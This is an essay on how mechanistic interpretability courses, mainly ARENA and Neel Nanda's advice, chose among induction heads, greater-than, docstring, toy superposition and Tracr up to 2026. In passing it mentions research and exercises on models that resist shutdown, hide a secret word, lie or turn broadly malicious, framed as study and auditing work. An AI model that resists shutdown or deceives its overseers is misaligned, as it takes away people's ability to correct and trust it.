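In 2026, beginners' courses in mechanistic interpretability still taught induction heads as core material and usually offered toy models of superposition as an optional extra. The greater-than circuit, the docstring circuit and Tracr were not a regular part of these courses, and apparently never had been. Nanda and Callum McDougall shaped most of this curriculum. Nanda wrote the advice and much of the software that newcomers used, and McDougall founded ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a London bootcamp whose free exercises other courses reuse.

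### Two hundred open problems

At the end of December 2022, Nanda published a guide to getting started and began a series of posts on 200 open problems. A newcomer could learn the basics from the guide and then choose a problem to work on. Nanda listed the problems in a table, sorted by topic and rated by difficulty. Many involved studying the small language models he had trained, for example to find out how a two-layer model differs from a one-layer model, or how changing the activation function affects what a model learns.

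One problem was whether a one-layer model with an MLP layer avoids the mistakes of a one-layer attention-only model, such as "keep … in bay", and if so, how. A learner could first give both models the same phrases and compare the probabilities of "mind" and "bay". If the model with an MLP did better, the learner could ablate the MLP and see whether the mistake returned. The problem needs very little computing power and has a clear first experiment, even though nobody has written out the answer.

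Another problem on the list, a single line in a table, led to the docstring circuit. Heimersheim and Janiak published their notebook, but no course seems to have turned it into a lesson. Somebody would have to choose the prompts, divide the work into steps, write hints and check that the code runs.

One post in the series was devoted to superposition and drew largely on the toy models of Elhage, Hume and colleagues. Nanda later noted at the top of the post that work on sparse autoencoders had substantially changed which of its problems mattered. Within a couple of years, the toy model had become dated as a source of research questions, though its lesson about overlapping directions still held.

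Nanda also published an annotated list of his favourite papers in 2022 and a new version in mid-2024. Both included the papers that introduced induction heads and toy models of superposition. By 2025 he was telling newcomers to skim the summaries, choose a few papers to explore, and read at least one carefully from start to finish, rather than read the whole list.

### How ARENA chose its exercises

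ARENA turned much of this material into a course. *ARENA 2.0* (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023) describes the second run, which lasted six weeks in May and June 2023. Eight days went to transformers and mechanistic interpretability, and many of the exercises drew on Nanda's open-source material. Participants liked this part best, giving it a median of 9 out of 10 for both intellectual challenge and structure. The chapters on reinforcement learning and large-scale training got 5 or 6 for structure.

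McDougall and O'Rourke thought interpretability suited a bootcamp because experiments give quick feedback, need little computing power or prior knowledge, and lead to many open problems. They also suspected that the field was popular with new researchers partly because courses like theirs had produced so much teaching material. If so, a setting that gets good exercises early will attract more learners, whatever its scientific merits.

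McDougall says he writes an exercise set by starting from working code, reproducing the main results while writing explanations to himself, and then removing parts of the code for students to fill in. He turns the places where he got stuck into hints. He wants each set to cover an active area of research, teach both theory and coding, run without much computing power, and end with a satisfying result, such as a plot.

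He started from a demonstration notebook by Nanda for indirect object identification (the John-and-Mary task) and from Anthropic's notebook for superposition. The latter calculated each feature's dimensionality inside a plotting function, where students would never see it, so he made the calculation a separate exercise. He decided against exercises on causal tracing, a form of patching that researchers used to study where models store facts. The ideas had been influential, but he thought that it was no longer an active research area and that students would find the work unsatisfying because it mostly involves carefully following one exact procedure.

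These criteria explain much of the choice among the five settings. Induction heads and toy superposition both give learners a striking picture to aim for (the diagonal stripe and the pentagon) and an idea that later lessons use. A greater-than exercise set would also end in a good plot, but it would teach path patching on GPT-2 small, which the John-and-Mary set already does. McDougall had found path patching complicated enough to need a careful introduction that starts with the simplest case, the direct path from a component to the output. A second set on the same technique and model would have been hard to fit in.

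### Where the five settings ended up

ARENA has kept induction heads early in the course. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, listed all twelve interpretability sets as of August 2026. Students build a transformer from scratch in the first set. In the second, they look for induction heads, analyse QK and OV circuits, and measure composition between heads. According to the project's code repository, everything in the chapter after these two sets is optional. Kaieda couldn't find the same statement on the course website and thought the repository might be out of date.

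There is also a practical reason for the early position. McDougall designed the introductory set to teach TransformerLens as well as interpretability, and several later sets rely on that software.

The superposition exercises have become less prominent. McDougall first shared them outside the course in *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders*, before ARENA's third run. They covered the toy model in far more depth than Anthropic's notebook, and he soon added a section on how superposition relates to double descent, in which a network's test error falls, rises and then falls again as the network or its training data grows. ARENA later split the material into set 1.3.1, on the theory of superposition, and set 1.3.2, on sparse autoencoders. McDougall recommended the second set to most people because it introduced both topics on its own.

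At the start of March 2026, ARENA added a large amount of new material and rearranged the old:

| Topic | Before 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Superposition in toy models | 1.3.1 | 1.5.4 |
| Interpreting models with sparse autoencoders | 1.3.2 | 1.3.3 |
| Indirect object identification | 1.4.1 | 1.4.1 |
| Linear probes | no separate set | 1.3.1 |
| Attribution graphs | no set | part of 1.4.2 |

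Set 1.5.4 is the last in the chapter, after sets on a model that checks brackets, one that learned modular addition, and one that plays Othello. ARENA now groups the toy model of superposition with other small models trained on artificial tasks. McDougall said he split the sparse autoencoder exercises because they had become very long. He gave no particular reason for moving the toy model, but the new position fits his earlier view that most students could learn what they needed from the other set.

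ARENA still teaches superposition. It listed the topic for its January 2026 bootcamp and again for the one in May and June, after the reorganisation. The superposition exercises are also among the easiest to do alone. Kaieda reproduced the pentagon, found an ordinary processor fast enough, and noted that students can do the exercises in a browser without installing anything. Most of Kaieda's difficulties in the course came from tracking array dimensions, not from the mathematics.

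Greater-than, docstring and Tracr are missing from both 2026 bootcamps' topic lists, from Kaieda's twelve sets, and from BlueDot's *Transformers and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a course unit that lists ARENA's sets in their older arrangement. Nothing suggests that an early version of the course included any of them, though one could have appeared briefly.

A student can still choose one of them as a project. The bootcamp ends with a week of independent work. In a 2026 call for applicants, ARENA suggested applying the method from the John-and-Mary exercises to other circuits, or improving path patching. Greater-than would suit the first suggestion, since the student could attempt it without help and then compare the result with a published circuit.

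ARENA also cut the time for transformers and interpretability from eight days in 2023 to five by 2026, while the list of topics grew. McDougall and O'Rourke had concluded in 2023 that interpretability took up too much of the course. ARENA has since added chapters on evaluating language models and on alignment science, which includes exercises on models that resist being shut down. To include a second or third circuit from 2023, the course would have to drop one of these newer subjects.

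ARENA also asks participants to rate their own skills before and after the course. In the January 2026 run, their average confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.2 to 8.7 out of 10. In the next run, with the new material, it rose from 4.3 to 7.9. The smaller gain is weak evidence that the new topics took time away from practice with circuits, because the second group also included many more doctoral students from outside AI safety. Self-ratings also don't separate the effects of individual exercises.

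### Other courses

BlueDot, which runs online courses on AI safety, made a similar division. The unit's main resources included building a transformer and finding induction heads. Superposition was optional, along with modular addition, the John-and-Mary task, bracket checking, Othello and function vectors. The exercises and probably much of the ordering came from ARENA, so this division isn't an independent judgement about which exercises are best.

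Better evidence comes from courses with their own syllabuses. David Bau's research group at Northeastern University teaches a course on the internals of neural networks. Early in the course, the group requires students to read about the logit lens but lists Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper on transformer circuits as supplementary, describing it as dense but foundational. The group also has an online text with a chapter on induction heads. So induction heads are still taught even where the original paper is no longer required.

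MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, lists *Toy Models of Superposition* under further readings for a session on evaluations, audits and whether interpretability could detect a deceptive AI. The recommended readings, which rank above the further readings, include a paper on auditing language models for hidden objectives and a well-known essay attacking the case for interpretability as a safety tool. This ranking makes sense because a student could discuss whether an audit works without knowing why five features form a pentagon in a toy model.

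Tracr is unusual because courses have taught its language, RASP, but have not had learners compile a program and practise interpretability on the resulting weights. Calvin University and GDR LIFT use RASP to teach how transformers compute, which doesn't require compiling anything.

### Nanda's advice in 2025

In September 2025 Nanda updated his advice to newcomers, dividing their training into three stages: at most a month on the basics, two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, and then sprints of one or two weeks, continuing only the projects that go well. He thought many beginners spent months reading papers when they should have been running experiments.

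For the first stage, he called the opening sections of ARENA's introductory set essential, particularly those on software, direct observation and patching. He also recommended the John-and-Mary set and called the one on using sparse autoencoders worthwhile, but didn't include the toy superposition set. He said a learner should be able to write code for activation patching and linear probes on a simple model such as GPT-2 small, but needn't learn to train a sparse autoencoder.

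His advice on choosing research was much harsher on small settings. He described two kinds of work as past fads, one of which was interpreting toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, including his own work on modular addition. He argued that researchers already knew such models are sometimes interpretable, and he doubted that any deeper findings would carry over to real models because the toy models were so artificial.

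The other was finding circuits by intervening on a model's components, as in the John-and-Mary work. Nanda still thought this was worth learning about and that patching was useful. But once researchers had found the small set of components responsible for a task, there was no clear next step. Each head or layer did several things, the full explanation was usually more complicated than the first account, and the tools of the time couldn't take the analysis much further. A new project would therefore have to use a circuit to show something deeper and less obvious about the model. He suggested attribution graphs as a more promising approach.

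Nanda aimed this advice at people choosing research projects. He placed it after the section on throwaway projects because beginners shouldn't worry about novelty or fashion while still learning, and he described his views as nudges, not instructions. He didn't discuss greater-than, docstring or Tracr by name. Greater-than and docstring clearly belong to the second kind of work, but applying his argument to Tracr means extending it, because nobody trained Tracr's models.

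His complaint about circuits fits greater-than quite well, since researchers still can't say what rule its neurons follow. But researchers later used known circuits as imperfect reference answers for automatic search methods.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

The advice reflected a larger change in Nanda's views. He had once been excited about reverse-engineering whole models, but by 2025 he thought that goal was "basically doomed". He had come to think that models contain some understandable high-level structure, which drives their important actions, and a very long tail of minor rules of thumb. Researchers can mostly ignore the tail when they want to know whether a model is lying, but not when they want guarantees or a nearly complete account of the model. Nanda now preferred work that uses a model's internals to do something useful for safety, an approach he called pragmatic.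 He linked to further posts on it that December.

This weakens one of the main reasons for starting with small models. Fully explaining a small network is a natural first step towards fully explaining a large one, but if researchers only want to detect deception or diagnose odd behaviour, a learner may be better off starting with a model that behaves oddly.

Most of the starter projects that Nanda proposed in 2025 were of this kind. He suggested extending the finding that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request, testing probes for true and false statements on newer models, and studying models that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow bad task. None of the five settings was on the list. Larger models had also become cheaper to work with. The nnsight software lets learners inspect some remotely hosted models, including one with 405 billion parameters,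 so beginners no longer need a tiny model just to save money.

One of the projects does a similar job to Tracr. Researchers had trained language models to keep a secret word, and Nanda suggested trying as many methods as possible to find it. The learner can check the answer, as with a compiled program, but the model has the full complexity of a real language model. Finding the word shows only that a method can extract a secret, whereas a Tracr model lets the learner check every step of the computation. Nanda valued models with planted secrets or goals for much the same reason that Lindner and colleagues built Tracr. It's hard to test a lie detector, for example, without a model that is known to lie.

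### Are toy problems worth solving?

In February 2023, before Nanda changed his mind, Stephen Casper criticised mechanistic interpretability for relying on toy models and simple tasks. Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in a series of posts called *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* that a person can often explain a small, well-chosen case by inspection and guesswork, and that this is little evidence that the same approach will work on a large network. He also argued that researchers should be judged more as engineers are, by whether their tools help with practical problems, such as finding a flaw that somebody has planted in a model.

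Casper also trained two small networks, an image classifier and a transformer, on labels produced by secret rules, and challenged researchers to work out the rules from the networks. Heimersheim, who had just co-written the docstring work, and Marius Hobbhahn published solutions to both within a few months. Their solutions were good evidence that interpretability researchers could explain networks without already knowing the algorithms. They didn't answer the objection about scale, because both networks were tiny and two skilled people still had to study them by hand.

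The induction head is still the best answer to the objection that findings from small models may not carry over to larger ones, but it is only one circuit. Nobody has traced the docstring circuit, for instance, into a widely used language model.

The case for practising on small tasks doesn't depend on scale. Since 2023 ARENA has published monthly algorithmic problems, in which a learner gets a small trained transformer and has to work out how it does its task. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* revived the idea with new monthly puzzles, each with a starter notebook and a trained model. In one puzzle, the model finds the largest number in a list. In another, it counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten, drawn from a set of ten. Bau Lab paused the puzzles for the summer of 2026 and planned to resume them in September.

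The counting puzzle shows why such a task can still be a good exercise. One method is to count how often each symbol occurs, take the reciprocal at every position, and add the results:

$$\text{number of different symbols} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{1}{c_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of times the symbol at position $i$ occurs in the whole sequence. For "hello", the same sum over five letters is $1 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 1 = 4$, because the two copies of "l" count as one half each. A RASP program could do this with one attention step for the counts and another for the sum. But a single head could also average the symbols' embeddings, and an MLP layer could then count how many symbols have a share above zero. Both methods give the right answer on every input, so the learner can't tell them apart from behaviour alone and has to look inside the model, where they may find a different method.

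Unlike a compiled model, the puzzle leaves something to discover. Its model is also small enough to make a complete explanation a realistic goal, which the docstring model is not. Nanda objects to this kind of artificiality in a research project, but it is not a problem for someone who wants a few days' practice at forming and rejecting hypotheses.

Researchers have also kept using small attention-only models. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), Rabin Adhikari trained tiny models from scratch on a symbolic version of the John-and-Mary task. A model with one layer and two heads got every answer right, whereas the known circuit in GPT-2 small involves 26 heads. The comparison separates what the task requires from what a general language model happens to use. Adhikari's models only had to choose a name in a fixed format,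 while GPT-2 has to recognise the situation in ordinary English and use the same heads for many other things, so the result doesn't show that most of GPT-2's 26 heads are unnecessary.

### The five settings compared

The table below shows what a learner gets from each setting and where it stood in courses in 2026. Some of the reasons in it are documented, meaning McDougall or Nanda gave them. The others are inferred from ARENA's criteria and timetable and each setting's known weaknesses, because neither explained why ARENA has no set on greater-than, docstring or Tracr. Nanda's criticism of circuit-finding is documented, but it can't be the original reason for leaving out the greater-than and docstring circuits. He made it in 2025, more than two years after researchers found them, and he still recommends the John-and-Mary exercises.

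| | Induction heads | Greater-than | Docstring | Toy superposition | Tracr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | low | moderate: under a day on one A100 GPU for the full study | low | very low: no GPU needed | very low: no training |
| Answer to check against | predictions from the weights | published circuit, incomplete | published circuit, unreliable | losses worked out by algebra | the program itself |
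| Main skill | reading weights and attention patterns | path patching through MLP layers | designing corrupted prompts | predicting what training will find | programming with attention |
| Link to real models | strong: found in models of many sizes | direct, but limited to one task in GPT-2 small | weak: one four-layer model | plausible, but hard to measure | weak: weights unlike trained ones |
| Ready-made material | ARENA set, TransformerLens | published list of nodes and connections | notebook, AutoCircuit list | Anthropic notebooks, ARENA set | compiler, TracrBench programs |
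| Place in courses in 2026 | core | no ARENA set; possible final project | no ARENA set | optional | no ARENA set; RASP taught separately |
| Likely main reason | also introduces the software for later sets | the John-and-Mary set already covers path patching | much remains unexplained, and few people study the model | most learners can go straight to sparse autoencoders | little left to discover in a compiled model |
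| Basis for the reason | documented | inferred | inferred | documented | inferred |
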